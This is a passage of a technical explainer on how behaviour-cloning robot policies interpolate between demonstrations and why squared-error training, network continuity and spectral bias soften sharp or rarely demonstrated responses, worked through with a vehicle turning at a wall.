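# How imitation learners fill in between demonstrations, and why they soften sharp responses

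## What behaviour cloning learns from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by example. Engineers record a person or an existing controller doing a task, then fit a function, now nearly always a neural network, that predicts the demonstrator's action from the sensor readings at that moment. The machine carries out the predicted actions. The method needs no hand-written rules, and no numerical reward of the kind that reinforcement learning uses to improve a machine by trial and error. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe behaviour cloning and other forms of imitation learning as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

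An early forerunner of behaviour cloning is the driving network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988). It was trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with a computed steering direction, and then steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990), the network learned from a human driver, with the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output.

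The method of behaviour cloning has changed less than the amount of data it uses. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 134,806 recorded runs (3,553 hours) of people remotely controlling a two-armed robot through 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and loading dish racks.

### From recorded runs to a policy

A demonstration is one recorded run of the task, stored as pairs of observation and action. The observation is the sensor data at that moment, which may capture all or only part of the true state of the machine and its surroundings. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a bird's-eye picture of the street and a few numbers as the observation, and two numbers, acceleration and steering, as the action. For the robot used by Allshire and colleagues, the observation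 consists of three camera images and 14 joint readings.

A policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, break the training of one into four steps: collect demonstrations, choose the form of the function, choose a loss (a measure of how far its predictions lie from the demonstrated actions), and adjust the function's parameters until the loss is small. For actions that vary continuously the standard loss is the squared error. With N recorded pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, training looks for

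$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2 .$$

The formula measures how close the network's actions are to the demonstrated ones, averaged over all the recorded moments. An error twice as large is penalised four times as much. Every pair has the same weight, so a manoeuvre that lasts half a second contributes only the few pairs recorded in that time, however important the manoeuvre is. Shuffling the pairs does not change the result. The formula has no term for finishing the task or for states that nobody recorded. At those states, the output depends on the form of the network and on how training happened to shape it.

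*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training robots to move among pedestrians, states the hope behind behaviour cloning: if the policy reliably reproduces expert-like actions, the robot's behaviour will resemble the expert's. The formula guarantees only that the actions will be expert-like on average, not that the resulting behaviour will be.

When demonstrators act differently on the same observation, the single output with the lowest squared error is the average of their actions, called the conditional mean. When those actions fall into separate groups, such as left turns and right turns, the data are multimodal, and the average may lie between the groups, where there are no demonstrated actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, distinguish regression policies, which output one action and are trained to minimise its squared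 error from the demonstrated action, from generative policies, which represent a whole distribution of actions. A common generative policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Policies of either kind often predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the machine carries out before it runs the policy again. Allshire and colleagues use chunks of 30 steps at 30 steps per second, so each prediction covers one second of motion.

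Engineers then check the trained policy in two ways. The easier way is to keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the policy's prediction error on them, called the held-out error. The policy does not act during this test, so its predictions don't affect the observations it receives, which all come from the demonstrator's run. Allshire and colleagues find a version of this measure helpful for comparing models, but not for revealing how they fail. The harder way is a rollout, in which the policy acts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Physical AI*, that a physical agent's actions change the observations available for its next decisions, so small errors can carry the machine to places where no demonstrator went.

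### A vehicle, a wall and a turn

The rest of the discussion uses one simple example. A vehicle travels at a constant 2 m/s straight towards a wall. The demonstrator keeps it going straight until it is 1.0 m from the wall, then turns it left through 90 degrees at 180 degrees per second and drives on alongside the wall. The observation is the vehicle's distance to the wall and its heading, and the action is its rate of turn.

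The turn takes half a second. The vehicle, treated as a point, follows a quarter circle with a radius of about 0.64 m and ends up parallel to the wall, about 0.36 m away. Suppose the run begins 5 m from the wall and the recorder stores 20 pairs a second. The approach then yields 40 pairs with a turn rate of zero, and the turn yields 10 pairs with a turn rate of 180. Successive pairs on the approach are 0.10 m apart. The last record of straight driving is 1.10 m from the wall, and the first record of turning is 1.00 m from it.

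This is a sharp response, meaning that the demonstrated action changes a lot when the state changes a little. A person watching the run would see the turn as its main purpose, but the turn makes up only a fifth of the data, and the change from driving straight to turning falls between two neighbouring records.

### What it means to go beyond the demonstrations

People who say that an imitator "generalises" or "makes things up" may be referring to any of three situations, and the wall example shows how these situations differ.

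The vehicle may reach a new state that lies between recorded ones. For a vehicle heading straight for the wall, the demonstrations include states at 1.00 m and 1.10 m but not at 1.05 m, so the policy interpolates there. The new state does not require a new action. A turn rate of zero would copy the action recorded at 1.10 m, a turn rate of 180 would copy the one at 1.00 m, and a demonstrator might have done either.

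Or the policy may output a new action that lies between known ones, such as 90 degrees per second. This can happen at 1.05 m, which is not in the data. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained ordinary networks on one-dimensional functions with a jump and found that the network's output passed through every intermediate value between the training samples on either side of the jump. But a new action doesn't prove that the state is new, because the policy can also output one at a state that is in the data. If some demonstrators had begun the turn at 1.00 m and others a moment later, the records at 1.00 m would disagree, and the policy with the lowest squared error would output a rate between zero and 180 degrees per second there.

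The remaining case is a state outside the range of the data, such as a vehicle 0.3 m from the wall and still heading straight for it. Every demonstrator turned away long before this point, so there is no demonstrated state closer to the wall to interpolate towards. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, warns that a cloned policy "may hallucinate actions" for states that lack representation in the demonstrations. Pomerleau met the same difficulty in 1990, because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. To add such states to the training data, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software into 14 further views, as though the van stood off-centre or askew, and corrected the steering answer for each.

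Florence and colleagues also trained networks by squared error to report the position of a small dot in an image. The networks did badly everywhere with 10 training examples. With 30, they did reasonably well inside the region the examples enclosed but still struggled outside it. A crash from 0.3 m is therefore weak evidence about how a policy fills the gap between 1.10 m and 1.00 m, and more data of the same kind may fix errors inside the range without fixing those outside it.

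"Between" has a clear meaning when the observation is a distance and a heading, but not when it is a camera image. Averaging two images pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, not the view from halfway between the two camera positions. Anyone who claims that a policy interpolated therefore has to say in which quantities.

### Smooth over states and smooth over time

"Smooth" is also ambiguous. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the requirement that similar states map to similar actions from the requirement that each action resemble the previous one. The first is smoothness over states, a property of the policy as a function. The second is smoothness over time, a property of the motion, which has no jerks.

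*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation between a policy's steepness and how fast its actions change. When the sensors are exact, the action's rate of change is the policy's steepness along the direction of travel multiplied by the speed at which the state changes. Between the records at 1.10 m and 1.00 m, the demonstrated turn rate rises by 180 degrees per second, so the steepness is 1,800 degrees per second per metre. At 2 m/s the vehicle covers that 0.10 m in 0.05 seconds, so the turn rate rises by 3,600 degrees per second every second. Sensor noise adds another term because the policy reacts to false changes in the measured state as it does to real ones.

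A policy can be smooth over states and still produce jerky motion. For example, if a policy's turn rate changes by only 40 degrees per second for each metre of distance, but a faulty range sensor's reading jumps back and forth by half a metre from one record to the next, the command jumps by 20 degrees per second twenty times a second. The policy still gives similar actions for similar readings, but successive readings are no longer similar.

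The opposite case arises with a narrow pillar in place of the wall. Suppose a policy steers gently and steadily left whenever the vehicle is left of the pillar's centre line, and just as gently right whenever it is on the other side. No run ever crosses the line, so no run contains a jerk. But two vehicles that start a centimetre to either side of the line receive opposite commands, so the policy, as a function of the state, jumps abruptly there.

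The demonstrator's turn at the wall is abrupt in both senses. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) measures smoothness over time by action jerk, the average size of $a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}$ over a run, where a lower value means smoother motion. The demonstrator's jerk is above zero because the turn rate steps up at 1.0 m and steps down again half a second later. A policy that never turned would have zero jerk until it hit the wall, so a smoother policy is not necessarily a better one.

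Smoothness over time and smoothness over states are logically separate, but training for the first may also produce the second. Ahn and colleagues study reinforcement learning policies trained with a penalty on the squared difference between successive actions. They prove that this penalty also limits how much the action can differ between two states that lead to the same next state: the expected squared difference is at most twice the penalty. They argue that neighbouring states often share next states, so the penalty also smooths the policy over states, and their experiments support this on the tasks they tried. If the same holds for imitators, which they did not test, training a policy to move less jerkily may also weaken its reaction to an approaching wall.

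### Sensible compromise or lost response

Intermediate actions can still help. The output layer of Pomerleau's 1990 network had 30 units, each representing one steering direction. Instead of taking the direction of the most active unit, he took the centre of mass of the activity around it. This allowed steering commands between the 30 directions and made the van drive more accurately. But Pomerleau had reported in 1988 that at a fork in the road, the earlier network might favour two widely separated directions, one for each branch, and that the steering command then often swung between them. A compromise would have been no better, because it would have steered the van between the roads.

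The wall example gives the same comparison in numbers. Another set of demonstrations might have the vehicle start at various distances from the wall and turn away at once, at 90 degrees per second from 2.0 m and at 180 from 1.0 m. A policy that starts at 1.5 m and turns at 135 degrees per second does something nobody demonstrated, but it ends up parallel to the wall with 0.65 m to spare, which is between the 0.73 m and 0.36 m left by the two demonstrated turns. In the original example, a policy that turns at 90 degrees per second from 1.0 m also uses a turn rate between two demonstrated ones, but its turning circle has a radius of 1.27 m, so it hits the wall.

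Squared error does not distinguish the skilled output from the faulty one, because both lie between recorded actions. When is an undemonstrated intermediate action a sensible response to an undemonstrated state, rather than a softened version of a response the policy has lost?

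## How a neural network fills the gap between demonstrated states

A regression policy that learns the wall example will output some turn rates that nobody demonstrated, however carefully engineers train it, because an ordinary neural network is a continuous function of the observation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All of these operations are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, and a chain of continuous operations is also continuous.

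The demonstrations contain a state 1.10 m from the wall with a turn rate of zero, and a state 1.00 m from the wall with a turn rate of 180 degrees per second. The vehicle can also be at any distance in between. If the policy reproduces both demonstrated turn rates, it must output every turn rate from 0 to 180 somewhere between those distances, because it is a continuous function and the intermediate value theorem applies. For example, it outputs 45 degrees per second at one distance and 90 at another.

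This holds even if the fit is imperfect. A policy that outputs 5 at one record and 170 at the other still passes through every value between 5 and 170. It also holds when the action is more than a single number. If the action consists of a speed and a turn rate, the outputs trace a path from one demonstrated pair to the other. The path may bend, but if the demonstrated pairs form separate clusters, a path from one cluster to another must include pairs that lie outside all of them.

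The argument requires a continuous output. If Pomerleau's 1990 network had steered in the direction of its most active unit, its command would have jumped whenever a different unit became the most active, even though each unit's activity is continuous. The argument also requires a continuous path of states between the demonstrated ones. If the observation includes an on/off switch, no state lies between "on" and "off", and a network can act quite differently in the two cases without ever producing an action in between.

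### How thin the transition can be

The theorem sets no minimum width for the transition, so the whole change from 0 to 180 could take place within a millimetre. A vehicle that chooses an action every 0.10 m, the spacing of the records, would on average make a choice inside that millimetre once in a hundred approaches. An observer could not tell such a policy from one with a clean switch. Continuity therefore proves that the policy contains undemonstrated actions, but not that they matter in practice.

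How much they matter depends on the width of the transition. The transition can be no wider than the gap between the two records, because a policy that fits both has to complete the change within that gap. Its minimum width depends on how steep the network can be. Giryes (2020) proves in *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* that for networks of any finite depth with standard activations, the steepness is at most the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the most its weights can stretch an input. If that product is 900 degrees per second per metre, a change of 180 degrees per second needs at least 0.2 m. If the product is 90,000, the minimum is 2 mm.

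For deep networks this limit is usually loose. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, note that for weights of a given size the limit grows exponentially with the number of layers. Giryes also makes no assumption about the training method, so his result narrows the possible fits but doesn't determine which one the network learns. Infinitely many curves pass through the same records, so some further property of training must explain why the network learns a gentle one.

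### The fit with the smallest weights

One such property is the size of the weights. Engineers often add a penalty on squared weights to the training loss, and some theorists argue that training keeps weights small even without one. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out which curve this favours in the simplest case: a ReLU network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of as many units as it needs. They define the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the added constants. The least cost at which such a network can represent a function $f$ is

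$$\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral adds up every change in the slope of $f$, whether upwards or downwards. It appears because each ReLU unit contributes one kink to the curve. A unit with incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$ changes the slope by $uv$ and adds $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ to the weight penalty. This amount is never less than $|uv|$, and equals it when the two weights are the same size. The smallest penalty needed to produce the kinks is therefore the total change in slope. The other term matters for curves that keep sloping at the far ends. For example, a straight line has no kinks, but a network needs weights to produce it.

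The curve that passes through a set of points with the smallest penalty is therefore a linear spline, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

In the wall example, a recorder running 10 times a second would produce records 0.2 m apart. If the network receives only the distance, and we leave out the end of the turn, the turn rate is zero at 1.2 m and at every record farther out, and 180 degrees per second at 1.0 m and at every record closer in. The spline is flat except between these two records, where it rises by 180 over 0.2 m, or 900 degrees per second for each metre the vehicle advances. The slope changes by 900 at each end of this ramp, and the curve is level at both extremes, so the cost is 1,800.

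A ramp half as wide fits the same records, but it has to climb at 1,800 degrees per second per metre, and its penalty is 3,600. In general, halving the width doubles the penalty. The one-millimetre transition in the objection above has a penalty of 360,000, 200 times that of the spline, and a true jump would have an infinite penalty. A network with enough units can represent the one-millimetre transition, but a training method that keeps weights small will not produce it.

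Savarese and colleagues warn that the spline is generally only one of several fits with the smallest total change in slope. They trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden units, on the same ten points. Both reached the minimum, but their curves were visibly different. This is possible because a gradual bend adds no more to the total than a corner does, as long as the slope keeps changing in the same direction. In the wall example, the straight ramp is the only such fit. A ramp with rounded corners would need a steeper middle to climb 180 within the same 0.2 m, so its total change in slope would exceed 1,800.

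If the records were 0.1 m apart, the spline would have to be twice as steep, and the network would need larger weights to produce it. Spacing demonstrations more closely near the wall is therefore a direct way to sharpen the policy there.

With the smallest-weight fit, the policy turns at 90 degrees per second at 1.1 m, where the demonstrator was still driving straight, and at the full 180 at 1.0 m. The turn starts up to 0.2 m early and reaches full strength on time. This fit explains why the policy produces intermediate commands that the demonstrator never gave, but it doesn't explain a turn that is late, weak or missing. Those errors occur only if the policy fails to fit the recorded demonstrations.

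A weight penalty can stop the network from fitting the records exactly. Suppose training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty of twice the cost. The exact fit has no error and a penalty of 3,600. A curve that outputs 10 instead of 0 at 1.2 m, and 170 instead of 180 at 1.0 m, has a squared error of 200. Its steepest stretch is only 800 degrees per second per metre, so its cost is 1,600 and its penalty 3,200. Its total of 3,400 is the lowest any curve can reach with this penalty. All of the error falls on the two records beside the jump, which mark the start of the turn.

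### More than one input

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to several inputs, where the cost is no longer a sum of changes in slope along a line. It uses the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. The transform adds up the function's values over each flat sheet that cuts through the space of observations, at every angle and position. The cost measures how abruptly these totals change as the sheets slide through the space.

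Narrow responses still carry a large penalty. For a bump of fixed height, meaning a response confined to a small round region of states, the penalty is inversely proportional to the radius, so halving the radius doubles the penalty, just as halving the ramp's width did. A vehicle that should swerve only at a certain distance, heading and speed needs roughly this kind of response.

Straight-line filling does not carry over as neatly to functions of two or more inputs. Ongie and colleagues show that, with one hidden layer, no finite weight norm is enough to represent a typical function of this kind that is made of flat facets and is zero outside a bounded region, even though its one-input counterpart needs only a small norm. They also construct a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot represent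 with any finite norm. The weight norm needed for a sharp turn with one hidden layer is therefore not a reliable guide to what a deep policy needs.

### Slow variation before fast

The smallest-weight theorem describes the policy that training might end with, while spectral bias concerns the order in which the network learns parts of that policy. We can treat the policy's output as a sum of waves over the states, where long waves give the broad shape and short waves add the sharp changes.

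A turn command that alternates between 0 and 180 degrees per second every 2 m, with one switch at 1.1 m from the wall, can be written as a standard Fourier series. The series is a constant 90 plus waves with lengths of 4 m, a third of 4 m, a fifth of 4 m and so on. The height of each wave is proportional to its length, so the shorter waves are lower but just as steep at the switch, and every wave adds 180 degrees per second per metre to the slope there. Five waves are needed to match the spline's slope of 900, and the shortest is 0.44 m long. With only the longest wave, the command is 72 at 1.2 m, where it should be 0, and 108 at 1.0 m, where it should be 180. With five waves, the values are 11 and 169.

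Networks tend to acquire the long waves first. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formal version. After $\ell$ training steps, let $f^\ell$ be the network's output and $f^*$ the best fit to the data. The difference between them splits into fixed patterns $\phi_i$, ordered from slow to fast variation:

$$f^{\ell}-f^{*}=\sum_i \alpha_i^{\ell}\,\phi_i .$$

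Each $\alpha_i^{\ell}$ is the amount of one pattern that the network still has to learn. Spectral bias means these amounts shrink more quickly for slow patterns. If the amount halved every 100 steps for a slow pattern and every 10,000 steps for a fast one, then after 1,000 steps the network would still have to learn about a thousandth of the slow pattern and 93 per cent of the fast one.

Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to the steepness that short waves require. The size of a network's weights limits how steep its function can be, and weights grow only gradually during training. Short waves also depend on precise combinations of many weights. When the researchers made small random changes to a trained network's weights, the short waves deteriorated much more than the long ones.

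The main experiment trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced samples. The waves had 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. A network can therefore soften a sharp response even when the response is large.

When the demonstrated response is sharp, a policy whose training stops early should learn the broad pattern, going straight far from the wall and turning close to it, but switch between the two too gradually. Further training should make the switch sharper. Unlike the smallest-weight fit, which smooths the switch only in the gap between two records, this policy is also wrong at the records themselves, so it can turn too weakly at 1.0 m.

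Stopping training early is often good practice, which makes the problem easy to miss. Rahaman and colleagues also trained networks on images of handwritten digits after adding a fast wave to the correct answers. The networks came closest to the original answers early in training, after about 200 steps in one test, and learned the added wave only later. Stopping at that early point would have kept the noise out. It can also leave out a demonstrator's abrupt turn, because the turn is fast variation too, and speed of variation alone doesn't distinguish it from noise.

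Mathematicians have proved spectral bias for networks with one hidden layer and very many units, first for evenly distributed inputs and later for uneven ones, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Beyond that case, the evidence is experimental. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), a review, reports the same order of learning in many settings, including training with optimisers other than plain gradient descent.

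It also appears in generative training. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) describes a small network trained to generate images made of one slow and one fast pattern. The training method was flow matching, which teaches a network to move random noise towards the data and which some generative policies also use. The slow pattern appeared quickly, but the fast one never appeared during training.

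Spectral bias can act strongly when the data leave the answer open. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an equation from theoretical physics that has infinitely many solutions. The networks received only the equation, the function's behaviour near one end and its value at a single point, yet their solutions came within a few per cent of the physically correct function. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to spectral bias and to the unusual smoothness of that function. Networks with ReLU activations gave less smooth curves and poorer results than networks with rounded activations, so the strength of the effect depends on the network's design. The bias helped here because the correct function was smooth, but the demonstrator's action changes sharply at the wall.

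### Fast and slow in time

Robotics papers often measure frequency over time rather than over states. In *Hyper-DP3*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined about 20,000 segments of simulated robot motion, each 32 steps long, from 50 tasks. They removed each segment's average and split the rest into 31 waves. The two slowest waves held 98.5 per cent of the energy (the sum of the squared values).

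When a turn is abrupt, faster waves hold more of the energy. If a turn rate switches from zero to 180 halfway through such a segment, the same two waves hold only 81 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fast part of robot motion mainly to sensor noise and small disturbances, and they rely on the robot's low-level controller to filter out errors in that part. That is reasonable for typical arm movements, but filtering out the fast part of a real switch rounds the switch off.

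A controlled test used a diffusion model, which generates data by refining noise in steps, as many generative policies do. The test used three artificial datasets, each with 10,000 sequences of 64 steps. In the first, the six slowest of the 64 wave components held 99 per cent of the energy; in the second, the six fastest did; in the third, all 64 shared it equally. The same type of network learned each dataset and then generated sequences in two refinement steps instead of the full 100. The mean squared difference from the 100-step result was 0.0020 for the slow data, 0.0028 for the fast data and 0.039 for the evenly spread data.

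Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest difference between errors of 0.0020 and 0.0028 to spectral bias, but the test supports this explanation only indirectly. Each error was measured against the model's own 100-step output, so it reflects what is lost by shortening the refinement, not how well the model had learned the data. The much larger error on the evenly spread data suggests that combining many frequencies is harder than producing fast ones alone. The slow dataset gives stronger evidence that short refinement harms fine detail most, since its faster waves held about 1 per cent of the energy but accounted for 82 per cent of the two-step error.

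### Large policies with camera images

No proof of spectral bias or of smallest-weight filling covers a policy with a hundred million weights and several cameras. The nearest measurements come from image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that raised accuracy tended to make the learned function vary faster overall, but more slowly close to the examples of each class. A network can therefore be smooth around its data and steep elsewhere, which is roughly what a policy needs to switch quickly between driving straight and turning hard. But a classifier outputs a category, so nobody can infer from these results how wide the transition in a robot's steering command will be.

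Images may also make sharp responses easier to learn. The images a vehicle's camera can produce fill only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values. Rahaman and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that a network learns fast variation more easily when the data lie on a more complicated surface. Near a wall with a visible texture, moving a few centimetres can change thousands of pixels, so a turn that is abrupt relative to the distance travelled may be gradual relative to the change in the image. This advantage would largely disappear near a blank wall. The argument is an inference from small experiments, and the size of the effect for a real policy is unknown.

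Some large policies make the opposite error. *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026) reports that diffusion policies tend to overfit meaningless fast variation in the demonstrations, which makes the robot's movements erratic and jerky. Such a policy has trained past the stage where spectral bias would have kept it from fitting noise.

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues give the most direct evidence against smooth interpolation between demonstrations. They trained a diffusion policy to make a robot arm grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the arm closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations, whereas interpolation would have produced a blend of the neighbouring ones.

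He and colleagues scored each generated movement by comparing it with all the demonstrated ones. A score of 1 means an exact replay of a demonstration, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between the two closest. Scores stayed near 1 at the trained positions and when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene. Even when they replaced a camera view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a movement close to one in its training data. They conclude that the policy behaves like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and recalling the actions that went with it. They also built an actual lookup table, which matched the policy's success on the trained cup positions with about 0.3 per cent of the computing time.

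This is consistent with the continuity argument. The network inside a diffusion policy is also continuous, and if all its random draws are held fixed, its final action changes continuously with the observation. The transitions between recalled movements were most likely so narrow that the test positions missed them, a possibility raised in the objection about width. The way these policies are usually trained helps explain why the transitions would be narrow. He and colleagues observe that engineers keep training until error is low on the training data and high on other data, long after an early-stopping rule would have ended training.

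At 1.05 m from the wall, a policy of this kind would either drive straight or turn at 180 degrees per second, depending on which record it matched, so the turn would stay sharp. But the policy would lose the ability to blend demonstrations when blending is useful, such as when a cup sits between two trained positions and calls for a reach between the two demonstrated ones. The score measures resemblance to a demonstration rather than success, so a policy can score well by accurately reproducing the wrong movement.

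A small experiment in the same paper suggests when each kind of behaviour appears. He and colleagues trained diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million weights reproduced only its training points when trained on 20 of them, but traced the whole star when trained on 100,000. A network with about 146 weights lost the star's sharp features even with 100,000 points, producing something like a hexagon.

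He and colleagues expect that larger robot datasets may move policies from recall towards real interpolation, but they tested only small ones. Allshire and colleagues released an average of about 690 demonstrations per task, compared with the 30 used for the lookup-table finding. No one has yet measured how a policy trained at that scale fills the gaps between its demonstrations.

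## Why training averages away quick and rare responses

More demonstrations narrow the gaps between recorded states, and a larger network can represent sharper changes in action between nearby states. Neither helps when demonstrators act differently on the same observation, because a regression policy then outputs the average of their actions. More data only makes its estimate of that average more accurate.

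### Why squared error leads to the mean

Take a single observation $o$ at which the demonstrated actions $a$ vary, with average $m(o)$. The policy has to output one number, $y$. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-y)^2 \mid o\right] = \left(y-m(o)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a \mid o).$$

This follows from writing $a-y$ as $(a-m)+(m-y)$ and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because $a-m$ averages to zero. The variance on the right is the disagreement among the demonstrators, which the policy's output cannot affect. The other term is smallest when $y=m(o)$, so the best output is the conditional mean.

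*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for a network that has unlimited training data and can represent any function. Such a network outputs the conditional mean at every input, and the remaining error is the average variance of the data around that mean. This averaging does not depend on the limits on steepness or the slow learning of fast variation, so removing them would not restore the lost response.

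Bishop points out that a network trained with squared error outputs the mean action, whatever the true shape of the scatter. It cannot distinguish one bell curve from two separate groups of actions with the same mean and variance. People sometimes justify squared error by assuming that actions scatter around the right one in a single bell curve, and *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that fitting such a curve to the data leads to the squared-error loss.

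A familiar example of this problem is a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s straight towards a pillar that is half a metre wide and 1 m away. Half of the demonstrators turn left at 90 degrees per second, and half turn right at the same rate. The mean turn rate is zero, so the policy drives into the pillar. Driving straight has a squared error of 8,100 whichever way the demonstrator turned. Always turning left avoids the pillar, but its squared error is zero half the time and 32,400 the other half. That averages 16,200, twice the error of driving straight. Always turning right is also safe and has the same average error.

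A clear majority doesn't necessarily help. If 70 per cent of the demonstrators turn left at 90 degrees per second and the rest turn right at the same rate, the mean is 36 degrees per second to the left. Holding that rate for the remaining metre moves the vehicle 0.16 m sideways, which is too little to clear the pillar, whose edge is 0.25 m from the centre line. The demonstrators moved 0.49 m and cleared it.

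*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested the obstacle case on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. Each policy received one picture at the start and output all 60 steps of the path. The regression policy followed the average of the routes, which was not a valid path in any of the four tasks, so it never succeeded. It also scored zero on a real surgical robot when the demonstrations contained two ways of grasping a piece of tissue.

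### The same turn at different times

Demonstrators can all make the same movement but start it at different times. Suppose they control a camera view, and after a cue they flick it 90 degrees to the left in 0.1 s, at a constant 900 degrees per second. Their starting times are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 s after the cue and a standard deviation of 0.15 s. The policy observes only the time since the cue.

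At time $t$, a demonstrator is turning if the flick began within the last 0.1 s. The share of demonstrators who are turning is therefore

$$p(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-0.5}{0.15}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-0.1-0.5}{0.15}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Everyone else's speed is zero, so the mean speed is $900\,p(t)$. The share is largest when the 0.1 s window is centred on the average starting time, which happens 0.55 s after the cue. The edges of the window are then 0.05 s either side of the centre, or a third of a standard deviation, so

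$$p_{\max}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac13\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac13\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac13\right)-1\approx 0.26.$$

The policy never turns faster than about 235 degrees per second, which is 26 per cent of the speed every demonstrator used. It stays above half of this peak speed for 0.36 s and takes about 0.6 s to complete 95 per cent of the turn.

Every demonstrator turned 90 degrees, so the mean speed still adds up to the correct 90 degrees over time. But the policy starts turning too early and finishes too late, so on screen the turn looks like a slow pan instead of a flick. When the typical demonstrator starts to move, the policy has already turned 33 degrees, and when that demonstrator finishes 0.1 s later, the policy has reached only 57 degrees.

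If a response lasts $d$ seconds and its starting times have standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged response peaks at $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$ of the demonstrated speed. Averaging therefore weakens quick responses most. With the same scatter of 0.15 s, the half-second turn at the wall would keep 90 per cent of its peak, while a flick lasting 0.05 s would keep 13 per cent. Reducing the scatter to 0.05 s would raise the peak of the original flick from 26 to 68 per cent, whereas recording ten times as many demonstrators with the same scatter would not change it.

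### Other ways to choose the output

Instead of squared error, engineers can train a policy on absolute error, which penalises an error in proportion to its size. Raising the policy's output from zero to 1 degree per second would bring it closer to the demonstrators who are turning, but they are at most 26 per cent of the total, and it would move further from all the others. The best output is therefore zero at every moment, so the policy never turns. In general, absolute error leads to the median of the demonstrated actions, which here is always zero. The policy would turn, at full speed, only if more than half of the demonstrators were turning at the same moment, which requires a scatter below 0.074 s.

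Another option is to divide the actions into classes, such as "turn" and "hold still", and train the network to give each class a probability. Bishop shows that cross-entropy, the usual loss for this, also leads to conditional averages, which here are the true probabilities of the classes. The network would correctly give turning a probability of 26 per cent at the peak. But if the policy always carries out the most likely class, it never turns, because "hold still" is always more likely.

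The policy could instead draw a class at random in each frame, using those probabilities. At 60 frames per second, a demonstrator's flick is six turning frames in a row, and each turning frame moves the view by 15 degrees. With independent draws, the policy also gets six turning frames on average, but they are scattered over about half a second. The chance that the six frames around the peak all come out as "turn" is less than one in 3,000. The total angle also varies, with a standard deviation of about 33 degrees.

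*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) describes the same fault within a single action. In its simulated claw game, the policy picks a point in an image, and any point on a toy wins it. A network that sampled the horizontal and vertical positions independently sometimes produced points outside the demonstrated set. In the flick, the choices for successive frames need to agree.

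### A policy that sees its own heading

Most policies observe more than the time. Suppose the observation also includes the view's current heading, and the recorder stores 60 frames a second. Most of the disagreement between demonstrators then disappears. At a heading of 40 degrees, every demonstrator was mid-flick, so the mean is the full 900 degrees per second. At 90 degrees, everyone had finished, so the mean is zero. The demonstrators disagree only at a heading of zero, where some are just starting and others are still waiting.

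By 0.5 s after the cue, half of the demonstrators have started. The next frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, which is one ninth of a standard deviation. Among the demonstrators who are still waiting, the share who start in that frame is

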